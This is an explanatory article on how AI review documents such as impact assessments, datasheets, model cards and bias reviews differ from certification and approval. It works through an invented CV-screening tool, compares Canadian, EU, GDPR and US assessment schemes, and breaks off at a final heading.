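# Documentation and Review of AI Systems, and How They Differ from Certification and Approval

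## What a review document, a certificate and an approval each are

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems write documents describing what a system is for, what data went into it, whom it may harm and how it did in tests. Usually nobody has certified or approved the system, though buyers who receive such a document often take it as proof that somebody has. Certification and approval are acts by a particular kind of body after a particular kind of decision, and most review documents do not include such a decision.

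Five kinds of document are common.

- An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it.
- Dataset documentation, often in the form of a datasheet, records where a dataset came from, what it contains, how its makers processed it and what it suits.
- A bias review compares a system's results for different groups of people, such as women and men.
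- An explainability review examines whether anyone can give reasons for a system's outputs, and whether those reasons are accurate and of use to the people who need them.
- A model card is a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations.

Some laws specify what a particular document must contain. Where no such law applies, anyone can call a document a "bias review", whether it is two paragraphs or two hundred pages long.

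### An invented example

In an invented case, a software vendor trains a CV-screening tool on 40,000 past job applications to give each new CV a score. An employer buys the tool and uses it on 2,000 applicants for its vacancies, and its recruiters interview those with the highest scores. Under EU law, the vendor is the provider (the organisation that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name) and the employer is the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

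The tool comes with a folder containing a datasheet on the 40,000 applications, a model card, an explainability review by the vendor's engineers, and a report titled "Independent bias review: passed" from a consultancy the vendor hired. The employer's staff have written an impact assessment. The head of recruitment wants to know whether anyone has certified the tool.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

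Certification is far older than AI, and its terms developed around manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international standards, maintain the common vocabulary. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), numbered ISO/IEC 17000. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to drafting requirements, still uses that edition's definitions.

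ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a contract. It may be as detailed as a number with a tolerance or as general as "safe to use". The thing judged against the requirement is called the object, and it can be almost anything, including a product, a process, data, a design, a claim, a person or an organisation. An assessment that shows the object fails a requirement is also a conformity assessment.

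Nobody can assess conformity without a specified requirement. If the vendor reports that the tool agreed with experienced recruiters in 87 per cent of test cases, the employer has learnt something about the tool, but this is not a conformity assessment, because nobody stated what percentage the tool had to reach. If the purchase contract instead requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8, meaning one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group, someone can show whether the tool fulfils that requirement.

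### The steps, in order

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) is a draft that explains, step by step, how to design assessment schemes. A scheme is the set of rules that describes the object being assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method for assessing it. Voting on the draft closed in October 2025, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists March 2027 as the publication date, so details may still change.

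The first step is selection, in which somebody plans the work and gathers what the later steps need, including a sample where nobody can examine the whole. For the CV tool, this means fixing the version, choosing the applications to test it on and deciding which groups to compare. These choices can largely determine the result. For example, a sample of applications for office jobs will show little about how the tool treats people who apply to drive a lorry.

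Determination means finding out about the object, and its forms include testing, inspection and audit. Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. For example, testers run the tool on applications that were not in its training data and count the applicants it selects. Inspection means examining the object and, where the requirement is general, relying on professional judgement. An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively to find how far the object fulfils the requirements, so the auditor must know them beforehand. By that definition, a "bias audit" with no stated requirement is only a test.

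*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that testing does not include an attestation, though it can be the basis for one. This is still true when a laboratory applies a rule and reports that its sample passed. Under the ISO/IEC draft on schemes, such a statement covers only the items tested.

The next step is review, which considers whether the first two steps were suitable, adequate and effective. The reviewer checks whether the testers had the right object and the right requirement, and whether they followed the method. For the CV test, a reviewer would ask whether the test applications resemble the ones this employer receives, and whether the smallest group had enough people for the ratio to be meaningful.

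The decision is the conclusion about whether someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC call it "the defining activity of conformity assessment". One person may review and decide at the same time, but both steps are required.

Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a positive decision, that fulfilment of the requirements has been demonstrated. It commits the issuer to more than a test result does, because the statement can cover the whole object and not only the sample. ISO/IEC mention certificates, marks, labels, database entries, letters and reports as possible forms. A document's appearance is therefore little help in identifying an attestation, since a plain letter can qualify and a PDF with a seal on the cover may not.

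Surveillance is the systematic repetition of the earlier steps to keep the statement valid. It suits objects that change over time. Some statements have an expiry date instead, after which the holder must start again. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw a statement, for instance when the object no longer meets the requirements.

### Where the five documents stop

The placing below is an inference from these definitions, and individual documents go further or less far.

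| Document | What its authors do | Where it normally stops | What would carry it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Collect and record information about the data | Selection, or early determination if they also measure the data | A stated requirement for the data, and a judgement against it |
| Model card | Report test results, intended uses and limits | Determination | A requirement for the results, then review and decision |
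| Bias review | Measure outcomes by group | Determination, even with a pass mark | A decision about the tool as a whole |
| Explainability review | Examine explanations, partly by professional judgement | Determination | A requirement precise enough to decide against |
| Impact assessment | Predict effects and choose measures | Determination, often with an internal review | A decision on a specified requirement |

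An impact assessment is harder to classify because it often ends with a signature. In the invented example, a director of the employer signs to accept the remaining risk and tell the recruiters to proceed. The director has decided that the employer should go ahead, but has not concluded that the tool fulfils any specified requirement. Where a law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment, the finished document can help to show that the organisation did so, but the object being assessed is then the organisation's conduct rather than the tool.

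A third party can also assess the claims in a document. ISO/IEC use "verification" to mean confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and "validation" to mean confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), an early working draft on assessment schemes for AI, treats AI systems and claims about them as separate objects of assessment. So a firm that verifies the 87 per cent in the vendor's model card confirms that the vendor reported a real result, but not that 87 per cent is good enough. The same two words also name a stage of AI development in which engineers check their own work, and the draft raises the concern that readers would confuse the two senses. The concern seems reasonable, since a vendor can truthfully describe a tool as "validated" when only its own engineers have checked it.

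### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify the people who do this work by their relation to the object. The first party is the supplier. The second party has a user's interest, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. For the CV tool, the vendor is the first party and the employer is the second. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties. The 2024 working draft on AI adds anyone affected by the use of a system, which would include the 2,000 applicants.

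The consultancy behind "Independent bias review: passed" is a separate company with its own name on the cover, but its work is still a first-party activity if it acted on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's control. ISO/IEC gives the example of an internal audit by an outside consultant. Independence here means freedom from the control or authority of someone else. A vendor in control can choose the sample and the groups to compare, ask for changes to the draft, and withhold an unwelcome report. Payment alone does not determine whether a review is independent, since certification bodies also charge the suppliers they assess. A more useful question is who could have changed or suppressed the finding. If the same consultancy worked for the employer and under its control, the review would be a second-party activity.

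The name for an attestation depends on who makes it. A supplier's attestation about its own product is a declaration of conformity. A third party's attestation about a product, process, person or management system is certification. A second party's attestation has no special name. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certification body, laboratory or inspector is competent for its task, so a vendor who calls a CV tool "accredited" is using the wrong word.

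"Self-certified" is also wrong, or at least confusing, because *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide on the StandardsPortal website, calls a supplier's certification of its own product a supplier's declaration. "ISO-certified" is misleading because ISO does not certify anything. According to *Conformity assessment*, a page on ISO's website, anyone who wants a certificate has to go to an outside body.

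First-party assessment may still be enough in two cases, according to Portail Qualité's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's official quality portal. One is a simple product with little risk. The other is a new and complex product that its maker understands better than any outside body, provided the maker has an accredited in-house department that is separate from design, production and sales. AI vendors can reasonably claim to fit the second case, since they hold the training data and know the model. They may find the condition harder to meet, because a testing team that reports to the head of product does not qualify.

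The overview still favours third parties, because the market trusts them more. The US guide says that the more dangerous a failure would be, the more independent the assessment should be, but it cautions that excessive demands raise costs and delay products. Independent assessors also need skill, because an outside body that tests the CV tool on the wrong applications will produce an impartial result of little use.

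### What an attestation does not give, and what an approval adds

Even a genuine certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee. ISO/IEC describe the statement as conveying assurance, but say this assurance does not of itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". If the employer wants its money back when the tool fails, it needs a warranty in the contract. If a rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim, the court will apply discrimination law, and a certificate is at most evidence. The words "of itself" leave room for a law or a contract to attach consequences to a certificate, and some do. That law or contract then determines what the consequences are.

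Unlike a certificate, an approval is permission to market or use a product or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions. This definition comes from Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary that goes back to the 2004 edition of ISO/IEC 17000. An approval can rest on fulfilment of requirements or simply on completion of procedures. An authority may therefore permit a use after the applicant has completed the right procedure, without anyone attesting to how well the product performs. A product with a certificate may also still lack a legally required permission.

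People do not always use these terms so distinctly. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft on schemes includes approvals, permissions and licences among the forms a statement of conformity can take, and the legal regimes for CE marking and medical device clearance each combine the elements differently. Companies use "approval" even more loosely. When the employer's procurement office marks the CV tool "approved", it has given its own recruiters permission to use the tool, on whatever conditions it set, but nobody outside the company has given permission.

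### Five questions to ask of any document

The definitions let a reader ask the same five questions of a two-page model card and a certificate with a seal. The 2024 ISO/IEC working draft on AI lists what a certificate for an AI system can contain, and most of the entries answer one of these questions.

1. What object does the document cover, and which version of it? The list has an entry for the system's name and unique identification, and another for its intended users and uses, including uses for which it is not meant. The consultancy tested the vendor's model on applications from the vendor's archive. The employer runs that model on its own applicants and with its own cut-off score, and moving the cut-off changes who gets an interview. Sometimes the object is not a tool at all: a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, for which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) sets the rules that certifiers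 follow, covers an organisation's management system for AI.

2. Against which requirement? "Passed" means nothing until the reader knows what the pass mark was and who set it. If the consultancy chose its own threshold, its result does not answer to the 0.8 in the employer's contract. The requirement can also be too narrow for the purpose. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and relies on a standard that covers only the cord and leaves out the heating element. For AI the difficulty often starts earlier, with finding a requirement at all. The 2024 drafters listed 25 properties that a scheme might assess, bias and explainability among them, and noted that a property was unlikely to stay on the list if nobody could turn it into a specified requirement. Their table of assessment methods and reference standards for those properties was still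 blank.

3. Who judged? This means the people who did the testing and the review, what they were competent to do, and which party they belonged to. The draft list has one entry for the bodies that carried out the assessment and another for whether anyone has accredited or recognised them. For the bias review the answer is a consultancy under the vendor's control, hence the first party.

4. Who decided? Judging and deciding are often the work of different people, and the draft keeps them apart, with separate entries for the organisation and person issuing the statement and for a legally binding signature. Somebody has to conclude that the object fulfils the requirement and answer for that conclusion. In the employer's folder nobody has. The consultancy reported on a sample, and the vendor passed the report along without declaring anything in its own name. The head of recruitment can take this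 as the reply to the original question: nobody has certified the tool, and the vendor has not even issued a declaration of conformity.

5. How long does the result hold? A certificate should carry a date of issue and either an expiry date or a date for the next assessment. Software makes this hard, because vendors change it all the time. The 2024 drafters asked how far a vendor could patch or improve a certified AI system before it needed a new assessment, and wrote beside the question "Not sure how to tackle this". A later draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), went out for public comment until 3 November 2026. In the meantime each scheme or contract has to fix its own trigger for a new assessment. If the vendor retrains the CV tool on another year of applications, the selection rates in the consultancy's report describe a tool that the employer no longer runs.

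## Carrying out an impact assessment

The employer's own staff wrote the impact assessment in the CV tool's folder, and nobody outside the company has read it. Most impact assessments start this way. Laws and standards prescribe several versions, which involve much the same work but differ in who must do it, who can see the assessment and whether anybody can reject it.

### The seven steps, applied to the CV tool

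Staff begin by describing the use, not just the software. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) divides a use into its purpose, the AI's capability, the organisation deploying it, the people subject to it and the sector. For the CV tool, the purpose is to choose whom to interview, the capability is scoring CVs, the deployer is the employer, the subjects are the 2,000 applicants and the sector is recruitment. The description should also cover what happens after the software has finished. Suppose the employer interviews the 400 applicants with the highest scores and nobody reads the other 1,600 CVs. A line copied from the vendor's brochure, such as "helps recruiters rank candidates", would omit the fact that a low score ends an application.

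Next they list who is affected, starting with the applicants and including groups that the tool might treat worse, such as people with career breaks or foreign qualifications. Recruiters are also on the list, because the tool replaces part of their judgement. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that Canadian federal departments use, comes with advice to form a team from several disciplines and to bring in lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations should, where appropriate, ask the affected people or their representatives for their views. An employer cannot easily survey future applicants, but it can talk to last year's, or to a trade union or disability organisation.

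The third step is to rate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on what the person loses, for how long, and whether anyone can undo it. A missed interview is hard to undo once somebody else has the job. It is better to measure likelihood than to guess it. For example, recruiters could read a random 200 of the 1,600 rejected CVs without seeing the scores. If they would have interviewed 10 of those people, the rate is 5 per cent, which suggests that about 80 applicants wrongly missed an interview. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 140. Assessors often multiply the severity and likelihood ratings, but on five-point scales this gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5), so the assessment should show the two ratings separately.

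Then staff choose mitigations. Each one needs an owner, a deadline and some way to tell whether it worked. For example, recruiters could read 50 random rejected CVs every month and report how many they would have interviewed. "Recruiters will be mindful of bias" is not enough, because it has no deadline and no way to check the result. Afterwards staff rate the harms again to see what risk remains. If it is still too high, they must be able to conclude that the employer should not use the tool.

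A director of the invented company must then sign the assessment to accept the remaining risk. The signature means most if the director can stop the project and has no bonus that depends on its launch. Real schemes do not always separate running a project from responsibility for assessing it. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the senior official who runs a programme is normally also responsible for completing its assessment.

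The sixth step is publication, but the people a long report concerns may not read it. Bogucka and colleagues compared a full assessment report with a short card listing the main risks and benefits. Their 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant used either the report or the card to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers had designed the card themselves, and a good email is only indirect evidence that its writer understood the risks, but the result still supports publishing a short version alongside the full report.

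The last step is to reassess after changes. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples of such changes, including using a system on a different population and upgrading its analytical capabilities. Security patches do not count, nor does retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works. By these examples, the employer would need a new assessment before using the CV tool on lorry drivers. The guide does not mention changing the cut-off score, although such a change could affect more applicants than retraining would.

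### Who must do one, who sees it and who can refuse it

| Scheme | Who must do it | Who sees it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions, fully or partly | The public | Depends on the impact level: nobody, the department's head or the Treasury Board |
| GDPR data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | The organisation, and the data protection authority if it asks or if Article 36 applies | The authority can prohibit the use |
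| EU fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, from 2 December 2027 | The market surveillance authority, and the public in summary for public authorities | Nobody in advance |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody, since it is voluntary guidance | Whoever the organisation chooses | Only the organisation's management |
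| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | The agency, with any waivers made public | The agency itself |

Canada's scheme covers about 97 federal institutions. It applies even when an official makes the final decision, and the government's guide gives the example of AI tools that screen résumés to select candidates for interview. A federal department that bought the CV tool would therefore have to assess it, but a private Canadian firm would not. A department that cannot meet a requirement must ask a central review board for an exception.

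The GDPR's assessment duty applies directly to the invented employer, which is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the applicants' data. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists extensive profiling for significant decisions about people among the uses that trigger the duty, and scoring applicants for interviews fits that description. Article 35 requires the employer to describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The employer must finish the assessment before it starts using the data, but it does not have to publish the result.

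The EU's fundamental rights assessment is newer and narrower. Article 27 of the AI Act covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens CVs with the tool would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private company would not. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already in use, but does not have to wait for an answer.

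The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed two paragraphs of Article 27. A deployer can now refer to its GDPR assessment or copy in the relevant parts, and the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire template. The regulation also postponed the duty. Under the amended Article 113, Chapter III, Section 3 of the Act, which contains Article 27, applies to recruitment tools and other systems in their category from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor who says today that the CV tool has "passed its EU fundamental rights assessment" is therefore describing a voluntary assessment, which the Act requires of deployers, not vendors, only once Article 27 applies.

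ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to organise an impact assessment and what to record. It sets no requirements for a certifier to judge against, so a claim to be "certified to ISO/IEC 42005" would be a warning sign. However, an organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system must assess the impacts of its AI systems, and the auditor will check whether it has.

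In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 2025 memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, and to stop using the AI if they cannot properly reduce the risk. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists impact assessments and testing before deployment among those practices, and includes access to employment among the matters that make a use high-impact. The previous administration's 2024 memo also required risk assessments and allowed waivers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

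An agency's own Chief AI Officer can waive one or more requirements, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They are also responsible for mitigating risks from high-impact AI, so the same person promotes the technology and decides when safeguards can be waived. Public disclosure gives outsiders some check on these decisions, but only after they are made.

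### How Canada's scoring works

The answers to Canada's questionnaire produce a score that determines what else the department must do. The current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. Questions about the data carry up to 55 of the risk points, and questions about the impact on people carry up to 52.

The department adds up its risk points to get the raw score. If it gets at least 80 per cent of the available points for its mitigation answers, it deducts 15 per cent of the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

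| Level | Percentage of the maximum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25 | Little to no impact |
| II | 26 to 50 | Moderate impact |
| III | 51 to 75 | High impact |
| IV | 76 to 100 | Very high impact |

Suppose a federal department assesses the CV tool and gets a raw score of 56 per cent, or about 95 points, which is level III. To reach level II, it needs at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 points. Its score then falls to 0.85 × 56 = 47.6 per cent. Any project with a raw score between 51 and about 58.8 per cent can drop from level III to level II in the same way.

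That one point affects which requirements apply. Under the directive as it stood in April 2024, a level II system needed a review by at least one expert, could make decisions without direct human involvement, and needed no approval. A level III system needed a review by at least two experts, a human had to make the final decision, and the deputy head (the department's top official) had to approve the system before it could operate. A level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The department's own answers therefore determine whether its system needs approval.

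The answers can also be wrong in a predictable direction, because the Treasury Board Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is strict for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient for risk questions. A department that does not know whether its training data contain a sensitive attribute gets the same score as one that has checked and found none. The instructions also tell departments to have documentary evidence ready on request, so somebody may catch a wrong answer later, but the score does not depend on that evidence being checked.

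The 15 per cent deduction rewards departments for planning safeguards early, and it can never move a project down by more than one level. Safeguards adopted later do not lower the level unless the department completes a new assessment. I view the deduction less favourably when a score is near the boundary between levels, because the department then has the strongest reason to answer generously, so readers have the most reason to ask for evidence.

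Point totals from different years are not comparable either. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points, so 70 points meant level III then and would mean level II now. Comparing scores therefore requires the percentage and the version. The lowest scores bring very few requirements. One completed form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a workload of claim recalculations, shows a raw score of 30 and level I. It lists the level I requirements for peer review, analysis of effects on different groups and public notice as "None".

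The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the responsible senior official approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and submit it to the Secretariat before launch. Unlike the questionnaire alone, this summary would come close to a first-party attestation. The current questionnaire refers to a reporting duty with the same subsection number as the proposal, so the directive probably now contains some form of the proposed requirement.

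### Prior consultation under GDPR Article 36

Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data if its assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite its planned measures. The authority has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases. If it thinks the plan would break the GDPR, for instance because the organisation has overlooked a risk, it gives written advice and can use its other powers, including banning the processing.

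For an organisation outside government, this is the closest any of the five schemes comes to an approval. An independent body with legal powers examines one planned use before it begins, and can forbid it. (Canada's level IV involves a real approval, but one part of the government gives it to another.) Article 36 is still not an approval, because the authority does not have to grant anything. If the authority does not reply within the eight weeks, the employer has no permission to show anyone, and the authority can still act against the employer later. The exception is where a country's law requires prior authorisation for certain tasks in the public interest.

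The procedure also has the same weakness as the Canadian score. If the employer's staff rate the remaining risk of the CV tool as "medium", they have no duty to consult the authority, and it never hears about the tool. Sweden's data protection authority dealt with a case of this kind in 2019, after a school board in Skellefteå had used facial recognition for three weeks to register the attendance of 22 pupils. When the trial was already over, the authority found that the board's assessment was inadequate and that the board should have consulted it, and fined the board 200,000 kronor.

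### What studies of completed assessments have found

Canada publishes its assessments, so most of the detailed evidence comes from there. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* compared a researcher's count of federal AI projects with the public register of assessments, which had 18 entries. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 entries by August. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the government's first general AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 institutions.

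The gap may include systems that do not need an assessment. The government told CTV News that many of its AI applications have no direct impact on individuals or businesses and so need no assessment. Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the registered systems are for internal use, which partly supports this reply. But internal systems can also need an assessment, as a tool that screens applicants for government jobs does. To count the missing assessments, someone would have to go through the 409 entries and decide which ones the directive covers.

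There is better evidence that completed assessments are vague. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It found that the assessment used yes/no questions for subjective matters, such as whether the stakes are very high, with no room to elaborate. The assessment contained little about why the tool might produce bad effects.

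*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared a single assessment with what applicants said. The assessed system sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas and can automatically find an applicant eligible, while officers make all refusals. The immigration department rated the system level II overall and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it never refuses anyone. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The department described bias tests and audit trails in the assessment, but repeatedly noted that these materials were not public.

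The researchers then collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Roughly 5 per cent concerned visitor visas, and in these people tried to work out why officers had refused them and compared waits of 270 to 400 days. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to arrive before the birth. The comparison identifies a plausible omission, since a system that sorts applications can affect how long people wait even if it refuses nobody. It cannot show that this system caused any delay, because the applicants did not know how the software had handled their files, the software may have shortened some waits, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample.

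The same department told Parliament in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) that nobody had ever found it in breach of the directive, and that it had scored perfectly on the compliance questions in a government management review. This is compatible with the researchers' criticism, because a department can answer all 106 questions, publish on time and comply fully, and still leave an applicant with no idea how the system sorted the file.

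There is less evidence about GDPR assessments, largely because organisations can keep them private. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) finds that earlier research is contradictory and includes few observations from after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. One of the main earlier studies, published in 2020, used a workshop and focus groups held four months before that date. An authority can make an organisation redo a weak assessment. In 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its risk assessment for the chatbot My AI. The chatbot stayed available throughout the case, which the Commissioner closed in 2024 after Snap had produced a more thorough assessment.

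An assessment can also lead a vendor to change its product. In 2021, an assessment of Google's education software for Dutch institutions found several high risks. The Dutch data protection authority advised against using the software unless Google resolved them, and Google agreed to changes. The assessors were customers who could withhold a large contract and had a regulator's support. The hypothetical employer, which has a standard licence and is filling one round of vacancies, has much less influence over its vendor.

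### The charge of box-ticking

Critics say that organisations treat these forms as a formality. In their study of the register, Das and colleagues warn that disclosure can become "a performative compliance exercise", in which the public can see that a system exists but has no way to contest it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that GDPR assessments include no built-in review by outside researchers or opportunity for public comment.

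The same work nevertheless defends the assessments as a useful guide to what companies should have to consider. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the Canadian scheme, made a more practical defence, telling Kaye that the assessments were uneven but had improved over five years. He said early ones often came from IT departments alone, whose staff knew the software but not the law or the social effects, and that quality rose when departments brought in other specialists. Departments do not have to work with his team, though he thought the assessments were better when they did. Deshaies has an interest in the scheme's reputation, and Kaye reports no measurement of quality. But *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the scheme's problems.

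The most persuasive defence of impact assessments comes from a critic, the immigration lawyer Will Tao. He told Kaye he was surprised when the immigration department published, alongside one assessment, its analysis of how a work-permit tool affected people of different genders and ages, a step he called "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". He and other lawyers, who had requested such documents before with little success, learnt from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. The attached analysis was the useful part because it had far more detail than the questionnaire.

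Neither side can say how often an assessment stops a bad project, partly because of the publication rules. A Canadian department publishes the final version, shortly before launch. If it abandons a project because of the first version, there is normally nothing to publish, so the public record covers almost only projects that went ahead. The first version would also show what the department changed between design and launch. Anyone judging the employer's assessment of the CV tool can ask for the earlier drafts. If the risks, safeguards and cut-off score are the same in all of them, the assessment probably had no effect on the decision.

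## Documenting the data a system was built on

The employer's staff could describe their own use of the CV tool, but they depended on the vendor's datasheet for information about the data behind it. The tool's scores are based on the vendor's 40,000 past applications, so a flaw in those applications can affect all 2,000 people who apply to the employer.

### From datasheets to machine-readable files

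Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed doing the same for datasets. They wanted dataset creators to read all the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They also wanted users to have enough information to choose a dataset sensibly.

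An early version of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, but product teams who tried it tended to skip that section, so Gebru and colleagues spread its questions across the others. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. A datasheet therefore covers whether people consented to the use of their data, but not whether that use was lawful.

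Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed a shorter format at Google, described in *Data Cards*. They made 22 cards with 12 teams and arrived at a template of 31 themes. A Data Card focuses on what nobody can work out from the data alone, such as why the creators left something out. Readers told the researchers that "known unknowns" mattered as much as known facts. For instance, they wanted to know whether a company was keeping a fact secret or did not know it.

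The newest format, Croissant, records a dataset's documentation in fields that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields, of which 10 cover basics such as name and licence and 20 cover matters such as annotators and known biases. Over 700,000 datasets have Croissant files. In 2026, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, made the second group compulsory for dataset submissions. Hosting websites can generate the structural information from the data files, but a person who knows the dataset's history has to supply the rest.

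### The questions, and which answers disappear

The datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset, starting with motivation, which covers who created it, for what task, and who paid. Contracts and old emails usually preserve these answers. Composition comes next and covers what each record represents, how many records there are, what the labels mean, what is missing, and whether the data identify anyone. Someone who has only the files years later can count the records but cannot tell what larger set they came from or how they were chosen.

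Information about how data was collected disappears fastest. This includes how and when the creators got the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and agreed. Employers delete old applications, and a company that updates its online privacy notice may not keep the version that applicants saw. *VIDS* (2026), a proposal for a medical imaging standard, gave four existing datasets an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three had no record of who made each annotation, when, or with what tool, and the fourth had anonymised the doctors who read its scans. The datasets are older than the standard they were scored against, but nobody can now recover the missing names and dates from the images.

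The processing questions cover cleaning and labelling, and whether the creators kept the raw data. If they did, someone can repeat the cleaning and see which records it removed, instead of relying only on the creators' description.

The last three groups of questions are easier to answer late. The creators list under uses what others have done with the dataset and what nobody should do with it, and they can add to the list as they learn more. Distribution covers who may have the data and under what licence. Maintenance covers who corrects errors, who deletes records on request and how users will hear about changes.

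### A short datasheet for the CV tool

The vendor's datasheet might read as follows.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | We created the dataset to train a model that scores CVs for office jobs. We paid for it ourselves. |
| Composition | 40,000 applications to six employers. Label: interviewed (6,000) or not interviewed (34,000). Sex is missing for 29 per cent of applicants. We have no data on disability. |
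| Collection | The employers exported the applications, dated 2017 to 2022, from their recruitment software. Applicants saw a general privacy notice. Nobody asked them about training an AI system. |
| Processing | We removed 5,500 CVs that our software could not read, then deleted names and photographs. We did not keep the originals. |
| Uses | Scoring CVs for office jobs. Do not use for driving or manual work. |
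| Distribution | We do not share the data. Our contracts with the six employers forbid it. |
| Maintenance | We have added nothing since 2022. Our data team answers questions. |

This is better than many real datasheets, and it contains some warnings. The vendor removed 12 per cent of the original 45,500 CVs. If its software had trouble with foreign layouts or with the files that screen-reader users produce, those applicants are under-represented, but nobody can check because the originals are gone.

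The more serious gap is that the label "interviewed" records a manager's choice, while the employer wants to know who will do the job well. Suppose the six employers hired 900 of the 6,000 people they interviewed. Performance records could exist for at most those 900 of the 40,000 applicants, or about 2 per cent. No research on the files can show how the 34,000 applicants who were not interviewed would have done. If the managers regularly overlooked good candidates with career breaks, the data mark those candidates as failures and the tool will tend to score similar people low.

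The 87 per cent figure in the vendor's model card does not help, because it measures agreement with experienced recruiters, and a tool that repeats their mistakes would also score well. Gebru and colleagues mention a real case in which Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender biases.

The vendor could collect performance ratings for the 900 people hired. These would help a little, but managers write those ratings too, and they cover only people who passed the selection. At a minimum, the datasheet should also say, "The label shows whom managers chose to interview, and we have not compared it with job performance."

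### What a reader can check

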